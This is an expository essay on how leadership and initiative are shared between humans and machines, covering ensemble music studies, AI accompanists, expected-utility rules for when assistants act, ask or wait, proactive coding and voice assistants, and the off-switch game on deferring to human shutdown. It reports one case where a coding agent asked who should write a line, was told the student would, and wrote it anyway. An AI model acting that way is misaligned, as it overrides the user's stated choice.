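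Influence in real ensembles doesn't always follow the traditional hierarchy. In *Synchronization and leadership in string quartet performance* (2014), Timmers, Endo and colleagues recorded a professional quartet that had played together for ten years. The players performed the first eight bars of a Haydn quartet 15 times, varying the interpretation each time. The viola followed the first violin, as tradition would suggest, but the first violin followed the cello. The second violin and cello adjusted to each other, as did the second violin and viola, though more weakly.

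The first violinist also played about 14 milliseconds before the second violinist and 15 before the violist. So a player can consistently play first while following someone else's tempo. An evaluator who treats the earliest player as the leader may therefore pick the wrong person.

After the 15 performances, each player divided 100 percent among the four of them, themselves included, to show whose timing they had depended on. They also guessed how the others would answer. Their accounts of themselves were close to the measurements, with the violist naming the first violin and the cellist naming the second violin, except that the first violinist reported hardly depending on anyone. Their guesses about each other were more conventional. Each player expected the others to rely mainly on their own timing and then on the first violin's.

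The study covered one quartet playing one short passage. The first violin rests for three beats in that passage, and the researchers filled the gap with the average timing of the other players. This may slightly overstate how much the first violinist depended on the others.

The result for the cello conflicts with Wing and colleagues' measurements of quartets, in which the cellists adjusted to the others more than the others adjusted to them. The music may explain the difference. In Wing's passage, all four parts move in the same rhythm almost throughout, whereas in the other Haydn passage the viola and cello play steady pulses under a melody, which give the player with the ornaments an obvious reference. The difference could also come from the musicians, since no one has had the same quartet play both passages.

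The first violin did lead at the first note, when there was no sound to follow. The violinist's bow movement before the note set the tempo for the passage. The lead went to the player who had the information, and once everyone was playing, the others had as much information as the violinist.

An average over a whole passage cannot show the lead moving like this. *A Kalman Filter Model for Synchronization in Musical Ensembles* (Carvalho, Li and colleagues, 2024) therefore lets every player's correction gain towards every other player change from note to note. A Kalman filter uses noisy measurements to estimate hidden quantities that drift over time. Here the measurements are the intervals between notes and the hidden quantities are the gains. The team applied the model to three performances of the passage that Wing and colleagues had used.

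In the first performance, played in normal concert style, the others corrected mainly towards the first violin, which has the melody. In the second, played with as little expression as possible, the others corrected increasingly towards the viola. In the third, the second violinist was the designated leader and had to start a change of speed. Near the end, where the speed changed, the others corrected slightly more towards the second violinist, who corrected less towards them.

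That is what a transfer of lead should look like, but the evidence is thin. There was one performance in each style. The team set by hand how much the gains could drift, and at that setting a gain would typically drift by about 0.07 over the passage even if the players never changed their behaviour. The estimate for each note also used later notes, which a live system would not have, and the team left testing without them for future work.

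### No leader at all

When two people try to keep a beat together, they seem to adjust to each other without a leader unless told otherwise. In *Follow you, follow me*, Konvalinka and colleagues (2010) asked pairs to maintain a given beat while synchronising with each other's taps. Neither person became the leader. Their intervals moved in opposite directions from one tap to the next (the pattern in the third row of the table), and the researchers called the pairs "hyper-followers". According to Ogata and colleagues, these pairs were no further apart than people tapping with a metronome.

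Professional improvisers prefer a partner who adjusts to them. For *Coordination and Consonance Between Interacting, Improvising Musicians*, Setzler and Goldstone (2020) recorded 28 jazz pianists improvising freely in pairs. In some duets both pianists were live. In others a pianist unknowingly played with a recording of someone from an earlier duet. Of the 26 pianists whose ratings they compared, 21 rated the live duets as better music and 24 found it easier to coordinate in them.

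In a separate test, 122 listeners also preferred clips from the live duets, although they could not tell which were live. In the live duets, the pianists matched each other's level of activity more closely and produced more consonant harmony. Their notes were also closer together in time, but only slightly. The cumulative distributions of timing gaps never differed by more than 2.4 percentage points.

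Listeners tended to hear the recording as the leader, and pianists playing with a recording felt they were in a supporting role. An agent that doesn't adapt therefore takes the lead by default, even if its designer thought of it as an accompanist.

Whether people do better without a leader may depend on their experience. In the mirror game, a theatre exercise, two people face each other and try to move as mirror images. Noy's *The Mirror Game* describes a version in which each player slides a handle along a half-metre track. Pairs played nine one-minute rounds, some with a designated leader and some without. Actors and musicians with more than ten years of improvising experience were better synchronised without a leader. Novices were better synchronised with a leader, and made a smaller range of movements without one.

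The follower's movement had a characteristic jitter, a fast wobble around the leader's smoother path, which Noy attributes to constant correction of small errors. When there was no leader, the experts moved together without jitter in either player's movement about 15 percent of the time. These periods usually lasted 5 to 20 seconds, and novices almost never had them.

Konvalinka's pairs and Noy's experts both lacked a leader, but the tappers reacted to each other on every beat, while the improvisers, in their smoothest periods, had apparently stopped reacting and were both carrying out the same prediction. In Noy's mathematical model, each player has one component that reacts and another that learns to predict the partner. Smooth joint motion can emerge when two such players are simulated together. *Design of a Virtual Player for Joint Improvisation with Humans* applies the leaderless game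 to a human and a computer player.

Partners can also fail to adjust to each other. In Heggli's experiment, most pairs adapted to each other even when they were counting differently, but a few, mainly pairs of drummers, behaved more like two leaders, each keeping their own beat. Trained timekeepers can do this for a ten-second trial, but in a longer piece, a fixed-tempo machine and a drummer who won't adjust would probably drift out of time with each other.

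Without a leader, nobody is responsible for the tempo. Goebl and Palmer's pianists heard a metronome at 450 milliseconds a beat before each take, then played slightly faster, at an average of 436. The leaders in Ogata's study also sped up more when they could hear their followers. These pairs had the same weakness as the accompaniment program that kept slowing down with its pianist, except that they sped up.

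Larger groups can also have competing leaders. In the four-person mirror game in *Coordinated Interpersonal Behaviour in Collective Dance Improvisation*, players have to decide whom to move with when two people start different movements. Timmers and colleagues cite earlier work showing that large ensembles need a common reference such as a conductor, but a quartet can manage without one. Papiotis, Marchini and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring ensemble interdependence in a string quartet*, describe a study by Moore and Chen in which a quartet was very precise, though no single player was responsible for that precision.

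The sensible starting point for a machine partner is probably mutual adjustment with skilled musicians and a clear leader with beginners. The advice about beginners depends heavily on evidence from novices moving handles along a track, so a designer should check it with beginners at a piano.

### How machines have shared the lead

George Lewis's Voyager is the clearest early case of a machine that isn't subordinate to the human. Proutskova describes it as a nonhierarchical improvising orchestra. It generates its own music as well as responding to the musician, so it keeps playing when the musician stops. Of the four arrangements, it comes closest to having no leader. But the musician may adjust to the program far more than it adjusts to the musician, in which case the program leads.

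Shimon, a robot from Gil Weinberg's group at Georgia Tech, improvises on the marimba with human musicians. It has three modules. One takes turns with a pianist, answering their phrases, one adds a sparse part that follows the pianist's beat and chords, and one improvises phrases from the rhythms and notes the pianist has recently played. The robot contributes its own material in all three, but the pianist supplies most of the timing and harmony, so the robot can play the melody while the pianist still leads.

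Shimon also has a head, which bobs to show the robot's internal beat and makes eye contact to help with turn-taking (Greer, Fleig and Dubnov, 2024, *Creativity and Visual Communication from Machine to Musician*). The bobbing continuously shows a pianist where the next beat will fall, while a glance gives information only when the lead changes.

Jam_bot, a program built to improvise with the keyboardist Jordan Rudess, can exchange roles with him. Zheng and colleagues note that it depends on training data in one artist's style and on handcrafted interaction strategies, which they see as limiting its use by other musicians. Handcrafting has an advantage for changes of lead, however, because a musician who helped choose the rules knows what the signals mean and can practise with them.

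Greer and colleagues divided the lead in another way, using a motorised camera to conduct a small ensemble. The camera's program contains a chord score that the musicians cannot see. The musicians hold each chord until one of them raises a hand to ask for a change. The camera then faces each player in turn and moves to show whether that player's note should go up or down, and by how much. Finally, it faces the middle of the group, lifts and dips, and everyone changes together. To get from C major to F major, for example, the violinist keeps C, the violist moves from E to F and the cellist moves from G to A.

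The musicians decide when the harmony changes and the machine selects the new harmony, so they share the lead. So far the system has only been demonstrated, with no measurements of how often players misread the camera. It suits only slow music because the camera has to signal to the players one at a time.

A machine can also show how sure it is. The AI drummer in *In a Silent Way*, which Jon McCormack and others presented in 2019, displays its confidence as a simple face while it plays. Experienced improvisers tried it with real and false confidence values, and communicating the drummer's internal state was associated with greater engagement in the music. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether the musicians used the face to decide when to take over. *ReaLJam* shows musicians the chords the machine is about to play, but not how confident the machine is.

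### An artificial singer that pulls less when unsure

Proutskova's 2026 proposal goes further by making the machine's confidence control how strongly it leads. She wants to add an artificial singer to groups that perform without a conductor, a score or instruments, such as those that sing traditional Ukrainian village songs. In some of these songs, the syllables have unequal lengths that repeat from verse to verse, so there is no regular beat for judging who is early.

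The proposal describes how singer *i* changes from one moment to the next as

*x*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = *f*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ(*t*), *x*₋ᵢ(*t* − *d*), *A*ᵢ(*t*), *q*(*t*), *c*).

Here *x*ᵢ is the singer's own state, including the place in the phrase, the expected pitch and length of the next note, and how uncertain the singer is. The second term is what the singer has heard from the others, after a delay *d*. The variable *q* is the song's structure, and *c* covers the constraints of the singer, the language and the tradition. *A*ᵢ, the singer's row in an influence matrix, lists how strongly each other singer currently affects this one.

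The program would fill in the matrix by testing whether one singer's recent timing and pitch improve predictions of another's next note that already account for the song, the group's common drift and the second singer's own history. Proutskova says that this measures prediction, not cause.

The artificial singer would then act according to its confidence. It could join the group in stretching a phrase, follow for a while, or reduce its pull on the others while the lead is unsettled. The last rule is sensible, but the agent can't apply it directly. Suppose the matrix for two humans and an agent looks like this (the numbers are invented):

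| Influence on | From Anna | From Olena | From the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | – | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Olena | 0.3 | – | 0.3 |
| The agent | 0.2 | 0.2 | – |

The agent can change its own row directly, by responding more strongly to Anna and Olena. The last column shows how strongly the two women respond to the agent, so it can lower those numbers only indirectly, for instance by singing more quietly or coming in slightly later. Following them more still reduces the agent's share of the lead, even if the column stays the same.

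The rule could also cause trouble if everyone followed it, because humans may well hesitate at the same difficult moments as the machine, leaving nobody to lead the group through them.

This is still a plan. The part that works is a tool that records singers on their own phones and aligns the tracks. It has produced 40 takes totalling about 2.3 hours, and 39 of them are of the same ensemble. The influence matrix and the agent's behaviour don't exist yet. Real-time singing synthesis isn't fast or good enough, so the first version would time-stretch a prepared vocal line. Proutskova intends to compare people singing alone, with a voice that follows a reference, and with the full agent, to test whether changing the agent's influence is better than simple following.

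### A weight between two commands

Robots that move objects together with people need a more explicit rule, because a table cannot go in two directions at once. A common form is

command = *w* × person's command + (1 − *w*) × robot's command,

where *w* is between 0 and 1. At *w* = 1 the person has full control and at *w* = 0 the robot does. If the person pushes the table at 0.4 metres a second, the robot's plan is 0.2, and *w* is 0.75, the table moves at 0.35.

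The rule makes the division of control visible and adjustable, so a designer can raise *w* when the robot has low confidence in its plan or when the person pushes harder. It fails when a compromise is worse than either command. For example, if the person wants to go left around a pillar and the robot's plan is to go right, averaging the two commands steers the robot straight into the pillar.

Musicians can compromise on tempo but not on key. On the consonance scale that Setzler and Goldstone used, a C major chord scores 0.65, while C major and F-sharp major chords played together score 0.13, close to the 0.09 for all twelve notes at once. An AI accompanist can therefore blend its tempo with the pianist's, but one of them should choose the key.

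Changing *w* gradually also makes the transfer smoother. Suppose the machine is playing beats of 560 milliseconds and the pianist wants 500. If the machine yields all at once, its beat shrinks by 60 milliseconds. If it yields evenly over four beats, each beat is 15 milliseconds shorter than the last. Switching all at once, at a bar line, is better for a change of key or the start of a solo.

The analogy with the table is limited because the partners in a duet each make their own sound. The weight can determine what the machine plays but not how much the pianist adjusts to it, so how they actually share the lead still depends on both of them.

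### A procedure for handing over

The movements musicians use to prepare a change are often subtle. In Goebl and Palmer's duets, the leader's head moved about 60 milliseconds before the follower's, but this difference was only borderline reliable. The pianists also raised their fingers higher when the leader could not hear the follower, possibly to help each other see the timing. Finger height differed by about 0.6 millimetres between the highest and lowest conditions, which a partner could hardly notice. A machine should use larger signals than these.

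The person's signals need as much care. Greer and colleagues found that raising a hand was a poor choice, because most instruments need both hands. They suggest a signal should be something the musician can do while playing, easy to tell apart from ordinary movement, visible from several feet away, and in keeping with the mood of the music. A pianist might use a clear nod, a pedal, or a very low note that the piece doesn't otherwise use.

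Suppose a machine has been leading a pianist at two beats a second, in bars of four beats, and wants to hand over the lead. It could do so in four steps:

1. Signal. At least one bar ahead, the machine turns its head or lights a marker, and shows the bar line at which the change will happen. If it has already committed to its next four beats, it has to signal before those begin.
2. Confirm. The pianist nods or gives another agreed signal. If nothing comes, the machine keeps the lead and tries again at the end of the next phrase.
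3. Transfer. At the bar line, the machine stops introducing new chords and ideas, and corrects more of each timing gap. For the first few beats it keeps its own internal tempo.
4. Fall back. If the pianist doesn't take over, the machine continues at that tempo with a simple version of what it was playing, then takes the lead back and shows that it has done so.

Confirmation prevents hand-overs that leave nobody leading, but it can leave both the pianist and the machine leading. Suppose the pianist notices nine signals in ten and confirms each of those, and the machine detects nine confirmations in ten. Without confirmation, one hand-over in ten would leave nobody leading. With it, 81 percent succeed, and in 10 percent the pianist misses the signal and the machine continues to lead. In the other 9 percent, the machine misses the confirmation and is still leading when the pianist begins to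 lead.

A second confirmation from the machine could get lost in the same way, so it is more useful to treat the pianist's playing as confirmation. If the pianist slows down while the machine keeps its internal tempo, the machine will play every note early. Several early notes in a row are good evidence that the pianist has taken over, and the machine can then adopt the new tempo.

The opposite case, in which the pianist keeps to the old tempo, is harder to interpret because the pianist may be leading and content with that tempo, or still following. The machine doesn't have to determine which while the music is going well, because its internal tempo keeps the two from drifting apart. It has to determine this only when someone must make a decision, such as choosing the next chord. If the pianist waits there for a full bar, the machine should play the chord.

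## Deciding whether to act, ask or wait

An assistant that talks, watches a screen or edits code alongside a person can act, ask or wait at any moment. It usually has time to ask, and its silence doesn't interrupt a performance, as it could if it were playing music with someone. A machine that plays the next chord because the pianist has waited a full bar has to guess that the pianist wants it to, because asking would take longer than the bar.

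### The expected-utility rule

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) set out a rule for choosing whether to act, ask or wait. The rule came out of work on LookOut, an add-on to Microsoft's email and calendar program. Whenever the user opened an email, LookOut estimated from the text how likely the user was to want the calendar. It had learned this from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. Depending on the estimate, it did nothing, asked whether the user wanted an appointment, or opened the calendar and drafted one.

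Let *p* be the probability that the person wants the help. The expected value of acting is

*p* × (value of acting if the person wants it) + (1 − *p*) × (value of acting if not).

The expected values of asking and waiting have the same form, and the system picks whichever option has the highest. With invented values, the rule looks like this:

| Option | If wanted | If not wanted | Expected value |
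|---|---|---|---|
| Act | +10 | −20 | 30*p* − 20 |
| Ask | +6 | −2 | 8*p* − 2 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A question is worth less than a welcome action because the person has to stop and answer it, but a needless question does much less harm than a needless action. Waiting is the best choice when *p* is below 0.25, asking is best between 0.25 and 0.82, and acting is best above 0.82. At *p* = 0.5, for example, acting is worth −5 and asking is worth +2.

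A system that couldn't ask would act above 0.67 and otherwise do nothing. A system that can ask acts in fewer cases, but it also offers help in many cases where it would otherwise have done nothing.

The thresholds depend on the stakes. If an unwanted action scores −100, perhaps because it deletes files, the system should ask until *p* reaches 0.96, where the chance that acting is wrong is only about 1 in 25. The lower threshold stays at 0.25 because the penalty for asking hasn't changed. A person in a hurry loses more when help doesn't come. If waiting scores −4 when the person wants help, the system should start asking when *p* reaches 0.17.

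Horvitz also gave LookOut less intrusive options. If it couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it displayed the relevant week and left the rest to the user. In one setting, it only put a red check mark on its icon when it would otherwise have acted. Suppose a mark like that is worth +4 if the person wants help and −0.5 if not. Showing it is then better than waiting when *p* is above 0.11, and better than asking when *p* is below 0.43. When a system has only weak evidence that someone wants help, a signal that the person can easily ignore may be the best choice.

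LookOut users could enter their own values or set the two thresholds directly. Horvitz did not compare people working with and without the program, so evidence on whether unrequested help is useful has to come from later experiments.

### What an interruption costs

Horvitz points out that an unwanted action does more harm the harder the person is concentrating on another task, which raises the threshold for acting. But welcome help can break concentration too. A simple extension of the rule is to subtract a penalty for interruption from the value of both acting and asking, whether or not the person wants the help.

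| Interruption cost | Ask above | Act above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| 5 | never | 0.83 |

When interruptions disturb the person little, the system asks in a wide range of cases. That range shrinks as interruptions become more disruptive, and it disappears above a disruption level of about 4.5, where a question is no longer worth the disturbance. This result assumes that asking disturbs the person as much as acting does, but a pop-up question can easily interrupt more than a small edit elsewhere in the file.

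A system that waits can also help later. Suppose *p* is 0.6 and a programmer is halfway through a function, so the penalty for interrupting is 4. Asking a question now is worth −1.2. If the penalty drops to zero when the programmer finishes the function, asking then is worth +2.8, or +1.8 if the delay reduces the question's value by one point.

LookOut delayed its offers for this reason. Horvitz timed how long several users spent reading a message before opening the calendar themselves, and found that they took longer with longer messages, up to a limit. The program used this relationship to time its offers, and could also learn an individual user's reading speed.

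### Programming assistants that make the first move

A code editor suits experiments on unrequested help because the assistant can read what the person has written and automated tests show whether the program works. In *Need Help?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had 65 students each spend 20 minutes with an ordinary chat assistant and 20 minutes with one of three proactive ones. Every version used OpenAI's GPT-4o.

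The standard proactive assistant offered three suggestions at a time, as one-line summaries in the chat panel that the student could expand or ignore. It waited until the student had paused for five seconds and left at least 20 seconds between offers. If the student ran the program and got an error, the assistant offered help immediately. A second version could also insert a suggestion into the code after showing a preview. A third, more persistent version reduced the minimum wait between offers from 20 seconds to 5 and offered five suggestions at a time instead of three.

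| Version | Increase in tests passed | Students who preferred it to ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 18% | 90% |
| With preview | 12% | 80% |
| Persistent | 12% | 47% |

Each increase is uncertain by 5 or 6 points, so the three are hard to tell apart. Students' preferences differed much more clearly, which a developer who measured only the finished code would have missed. The persistent assistant helped students pass more tests, but more than half of them did not prefer it, and several called it distracting or annoying.

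Students expanded more suggestions from the persistent version than from the standard one (9.5 per task against 6.4) but copied fewer (2.1 against 3.1). These differences were not statistically reliable, though they are consistent with the complaints. Frequency may not be the full explanation, because Chen and colleagues also removed some of the instructions that guided the persistent version's suggestions.

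A bigger problem with the gain in tests passed is that the ordinary chat assistant, unlike the proactive ones, couldn't read the student's code. One student called it "pretty useless" for that reason. Some of the 12 to 18 percent gain may therefore come from access to the code, and an assistant that reads the code but waits for questions might achieve that part too.

*Assistance or Disruption?* (Pu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) used a closer comparison, in which the baseline was the same agent without its unprompted behaviour. Eighteen computer science students each wrote three small Python programs, using a different version of a GPT-4 agent for each. The baseline only answered requests. The second version also sent messages and edited the code unprompted. The third added a visible cursor, a bubble showing what the agent was doing, and a way for students to attach conversations to particular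 lines of code.

The students took just under 17 minutes per program on average, with no reliable difference between versions. They spent about 19 seconds making sense of each contribution from the proactive agents, compared with 35 for the agent that only answered, but they didn't finish sooner, perhaps because the proactive agents gave them more to read. With 18 people and tasks that nearly everyone finished, the experiment could also have missed a modest gain.

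The students rated how disruptive each agent was on a seven-point scale. The agent that only answered scored 1.6, the proactive agent without a cursor scored 4.6, and the one with a cursor scored 3.8. Pu and colleagues conclude that the cursor and attached conversations made the proactive agent less disruptive. That is plausible, and several students said the cursor helped them follow the agent's work, but the difference between 4.6 and 3.8 was not statistically significant.

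### Which moments worked

The proactive agents in this experiment used six triggers for intervening. Pu and colleagues based them partly on earlier research, which found that people mind interruptions less when their mental workload is low and when they have just finished one part of a task. The students engaged with 53 percent of the agents' 398 interventions, ignored or missed 35 percent, and found 12 percent disruptive enough to dismiss or undo.

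| Trigger | What happened |
|---|---|
| Pasting more than one line of code | 73% engagement |
| Writing a comment, then starting a new line | 69% engagement, but some students had written the comment only for themselves |
| Running the program | 67% engagement |
| Finishing a block of code | students ignored about half; many messages only acknowledged the code and offered more help |
| Selecting code for 15 seconds | many false alarms, because some students select code to focus on it |
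| Doing nothing for 30 seconds | unpopular, because the student was usually thinking |

A good time for the agent to step in is when the person runs a program. The person has finished something and is waiting for the result, and the output gives the agent something specific to respond to. Musicians can come in at the end of a phrase for much the same reason. After returning to the agent that only answered questions, one student missed having immediate feedback on failed tests.

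Messages sent after a block of code was finished also came at a natural boundary, but they did poorly, so good timing isn't enough. Many of them contained nothing useful. Under the expected-utility rule, such a message can't be worth +6, even at the perfect moment.

Pauses were the most misleading signal. The agent treated 30 seconds of inactivity as a sign that students were stuck or had a low workload, when they were often working through a hard problem in their heads. They wanted to try for themselves before asking for help. Chen's standard assistant waited for a pause of only five seconds, and most students still liked its timing. This is probably because a collapsed summary in a side panel is easy to ignore, while an agent that sends messages and edits the file is much harder to work around.

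Pu and colleagues also report that more disruptions occurred while students were writing planned code than at other stages. Of the 55 disruptions their percentages imply, 18 occurred then, 4 during debugging and 1 during refactoring (reorganising code that already works). But writing code accounted for 38 percent of all interactions and only 33 percent of disruptions, so disruptions were slightly less frequent per interaction than average. They were about twice as common, per interaction, across the remaining stages, such as designing the program, reading code and tidying it up. This comparison is rough because the interactions include students' own requests, but it gives designers little reason to single out writing code as the time for the system to stay silent. Debugging looks like a good time to help by either measure.

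Both experiments used models from 2023 and 2024 that are far weaker than today's. A current model would probably make more relevant suggestions, which raises *p*, but it would have less effect on how much an interruption disrupts someone who is thinking.

A question is also worth asking only if the answer changes what the system does. One student recalled an agent asking which of them should write a line of code. The student said "I'll write it", but the agent agreed to do it and wrote the line itself.

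### Voice models that decide while they listen

In conversation, most of these decisions concern silence. When a speaker pauses, the assistant has to judge whether the person has finished or is still thinking. Older voice systems used a turn detector, a small component separate from the language model, to make this judgment. Uberti and Malkani, in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI in six months*, explain that the detector could cut the user off by responding too soon or make the reply feel sluggish by responding too late. The language model could start work only after the detector had decided. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* adds that detection relied on silence, so a short pause or background noise could be mistaken for the end of a turn. The Continuator, which treated about a quarter of a second of silence as the end of a musical phrase, had the same weakness.

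An invented example shows how much worse a detector does when it measures only silence. Suppose pauses for thought last half a second on average, with short ones more common than long ones (an exponential distribution). Speaking is worth +10 if the person has finished and −20 if not. If there is no time to ask, the assistant should speak once the probability that the person has finished passes 0.67. How soon that happens depends on the words before the pause.

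| What came before the pause | Chance at the start that the person has finished | Silence needed before speaking |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 0.5 | 0.35 seconds |
| A complete question | 0.9 | none |
| A sentence ending in "and" | 0.05 | 1.8 seconds |

A detector that ignores the words has to apply the same wait to every pause. If it waited 0.35 seconds, it would interrupt half of all pauses for thought. To interrupt only 5 percent, it would have to wait 1.5 seconds before every reply, even to simple questions. A system that uses the words can reply quickly after a question and wait longer when the speaker pauses after "and".

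In May 2026, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab previewed a model that makes this judgment itself. According to the lab's *Interaction Models*, the model alternates between taking in 200 milliseconds of audio, video and text and generating 200 milliseconds of output, a cycle the lab calls a micro-turn. Silence and overlapping speech are part of the input, so the model can stay quiet, talk over the user to translate, or interrupt when the user makes a mistake. The lab argues that a separate detector limits the whole system because the detector is much less intelligent than the model it controls.

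Such a short cycle leaves little time for reasoning, so the model sends the full conversation to a second model, which handles slow work such as web searches and multi-step problems in the background. The first model keeps talking and listening in the meantime. When results come back, it has to choose a suitable moment to mention them, just as it has to choose when to interrupt.

The micro-turn also makes a false start less harmful, because the model can react within about a fifth of a second if the user starts speaking again. Changing the payoff for wrongly speaking from −20 to −5 would lower the threshold for speaking from 0.67 to 0.33. A fifth of a second is still too slow for playing music in time.

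The model in OpenAI's later system still has to guess whether a pause means the speaker has finished, but it has better evidence and can revise its guess several times a second. *One model talks, another one thinks*, a commentary on the system, therefore goes too far in arguing that this design makes guessing about pauses redundant.

Larger interaction models might judge pauses better, but Thinking Machines Lab's larger models are still too slow to serve to users. The model it previewed has 276 billion parameters, with 12 billion active at a time. Long sessions are difficult because continuous audio and video quickly fill the model's context. The experience also gets much worse on a poor internet connection. The lab's model scored higher than its rivals on tests of interactivity, but some of those tests used recorded speakers, who can't react when the model interrupts them.

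### What has followed

Several companies already had real-time models when Thinking Machines Lab announced its own. *Built-In Conversational Interactivity* (2026) lists MiniCPM-o 4.5 from OpenBMB in February, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 Omni in March, and OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 in May. Smaller models such as Moshi and Nvidia's PersonaPlex also worked without a turn detector, though the lab notes that they aimed for speed more than intelligence. The Decoder's *ChatGPT can now listen and talk at the same time* describes PersonaPlex as open source and similar to the system OpenAI released that summer.

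That system, GPT-Live, reached ChatGPT users on 8 July. It decides many times a second whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or use a tool. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new GPT-Live lets ChatGPT listen and speak at the same time*, it can also say "mhmm" while the user talks, and at launch it handed harder questions to GPT-5.5. The "mhmm" is a useful addition to the three options because it lets the system show that it is listening without taking the turn. In September, OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* announced that developers could build the model into their own products.

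*DuplexOmni* (2026) uses the same division of labour. It pairs an interaction layer, which handles live audio and video, with a thinking layer that developers can swap for another, so the interaction layer doesn't need retraining whenever a better reasoning model appears. Thinking Machines Lab planned a wider release of its interaction model for later in 2026. In July it released a general model with open weights, and its *Inkling* (2026) still refers to the interaction model as a preview.

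### Learning when to stay silent

An AI system often can't tell from sound alone when to speak. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, a person asks an assistant to count their push-ups. A system that waits for the person to finish speaking before it responds may say "Sure thing!" and then stay silent, because the person is exercising, not talking. To count the push-ups aloud, it has to use the video to decide when to speak.

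Earlier video models often relied on a hand-tuned threshold to decide when to reply, or on training data in which people had marked the exact moment for each reply. *MMDuet2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids both. At each step, the model receives the dialogue and video so far and chooses whether to reply or stay silent. The team trained it on 52,000 videos, first with example dialogues and then with reinforcement learning that rewarded timely and correct replies. It outperformed earlier proactive video models in timing and quality.

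A model that learns when to speak still needs someone to decide how much reward silence earns. Suppose a correct and timely reply earns 100 points, silence earns 25 and a wrong reply earns 0. A model that maximises this reward will learn to speak whenever its chance of being right exceeds 25 percent. If silence earns 60 points, it will speak only when that chance exceeds 60 percent. The designer therefore sets the threshold indirectly, through the reward, and it may not match what users would choose.

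A user can also tell the assistant in advance when to step in, for example by saying "interrupt when I say something wrong." That instruction holds for the whole session, so the assistant only has to judge whether the person has made a mistake, which is usually easier than judging whether the person wants to hear about it.

### Where the threshold rule fails

The rule depends on an accurate estimate of *p*. Suppose a coding assistant puts the chance that a programmer wants an edit at 0.9 when the true chance is 0.6. It makes the edit, which has an expected value of −2, when asking would have had an expected value of +2.8. Overconfidence does the most damage near the upper threshold, where it leads the assistant to act when it should ask.

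It is hard to correct the estimate from users' reactions, which are often ambiguous. Chen's students could accept or delete each suggestion, and they accepted 69 and deleted 6. An assistant that learned from those clicks would estimate *p* at 0.92, even though students neither accepted nor deleted most suggestions. A person who ignores a suggestion may have rejected it or never noticed it. Even acceptance may not mean approval, since a programmer may keep an edit only because undoing it is a nuisance.

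People also differ in when they want help, and their preferences change. Three of Pu's students welcomed help after an error, while two others opposed it because they feared it would complicate debugging. An assistant can learn a user's preference fairly quickly. Suppose half of users want help after 70 percent of their errors and the other half after only 20 percent. With the original values, and no extra penalty for interrupting, the assistant starts by asking everyone. After two refusals from the same person, its estimate of the probability that they will want help with the next error falls from 0.45 to 0.26, just above the threshold for asking. After a third refusal, the estimate falls to 0.23 and the assistant stops asking.

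At that point the assistant also stops learning, because it gets no new acceptances or refusals. If the person later moves to an unfamiliar part of the program and would now like help, the assistant can't tell. Chen's assistants had a button for requesting help, which solves part of the problem. The assistant could also make an occasional new offer when the task clearly changes.

Preferences can shift within a single session. Half of Pu's students came to rely on the agent to write code while they reviewed it. For them, an edit that would have been an intrusion at the start was probably welcome by the end. But one of these students noticed paying less attention to what the agent was writing, and others worried about maintaining code they didn't fully understand. Under the rule, every edit the person wants at the time counts as a benefit, even if they accept so many that they can no longer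 explain the program.

The last weakness is that the rule treats each decision separately, while the annoyance of interruptions adds up. Suppose each question is worth +1 on its own, but each one asked lowers the value of the next by 0.2. The second question is then worth 0.8, and the sixth is worth nothing. An assistant that asks five questions gains 3 points. One that asks 12, because each looks worthwhile in isolation, ends up at −1.2, which is worse than asking none. Chen's persistent assistant may have had this problem, since its suggestions helped with the tests but arrived too often.

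Deciding whether to act, ask or wait is harder for concurrent models because they do it so often. A model that works in 200-millisecond steps makes 18,000 decisions an hour. If it wrongly speaks in one step out of 1,000, it will interrupt 18 times an hour.

One remedy is to raise the threshold after each interruption and let it fall again over time. Pu's agent did something like this by adding 30 seconds to its waiting time whenever a student ignored an offer of help during a pause. A fixed limit, such as five interruptions an hour, is simpler but can block the most important interruption. If the assistant instead subtracts the user's accumulated annoyance from the value of speaking, it will hold back a sixth suggestion about variable names but still warn a programmer that the next command will erase the database.

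## When a system should obey although it disagrees

Suppose an assistant warns a programmer that the next command will erase the database, and the programmer tells it to go ahead. If the database is the programmer's own test copy, the assistant should run the command. If it holds customers' records and the programmer has no authority to delete them, the assistant should refuse, even if the programmer insists.

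Deference can mean following someone's lead on how to do a task, or respecting limits on what one may do at all. A system can rightly take a lot of initiative as long as it stays within those limits. For example, a pianist may be delighted when an AI accompanist reharmonises a verse without asking, but appalled if it keeps playing after the pianist presses stop.

### Why uncertainty makes deferring worthwhile

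Much of the theory uses assistance games, in which a human and a machine act in the same environment and receive the same reward. Only the human knows the goal, *θ*, that determines this reward. Both try to maximise the expected total of *R*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; *θ*), where *s* is the state of the environment and *a*ᴴ and *a*ᴿ are the human's and the machine's actions. The machine has to infer *θ* from what the human does. An order is therefore evidence about the goal, and the machine's reason to obey depends on how good that evidence is.

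*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces the question to a single decision. A machine is considering an action worth *U* to the human, but it has only a probability distribution for *U*. It can act at once, which is worth E[*U*] on average, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or announce the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the machine off.

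A human who never errs allows the action when *U* is positive and stops it when *U* is negative, so waiting is worth E[max(*U*, 0)]. Because max(*U*, 0) is never smaller than *U* or 0, waiting is at least as good as acting immediately, which is worth E[*U*], and not acting, which is worth 0. If the action might turn out either good or bad, waiting is strictly better than both.

The argument works only if the human's choice depends on *U*. If the human pressed the off switch at random, waiting would yield some fraction of E[*U*], so the machine would never gain by waiting.

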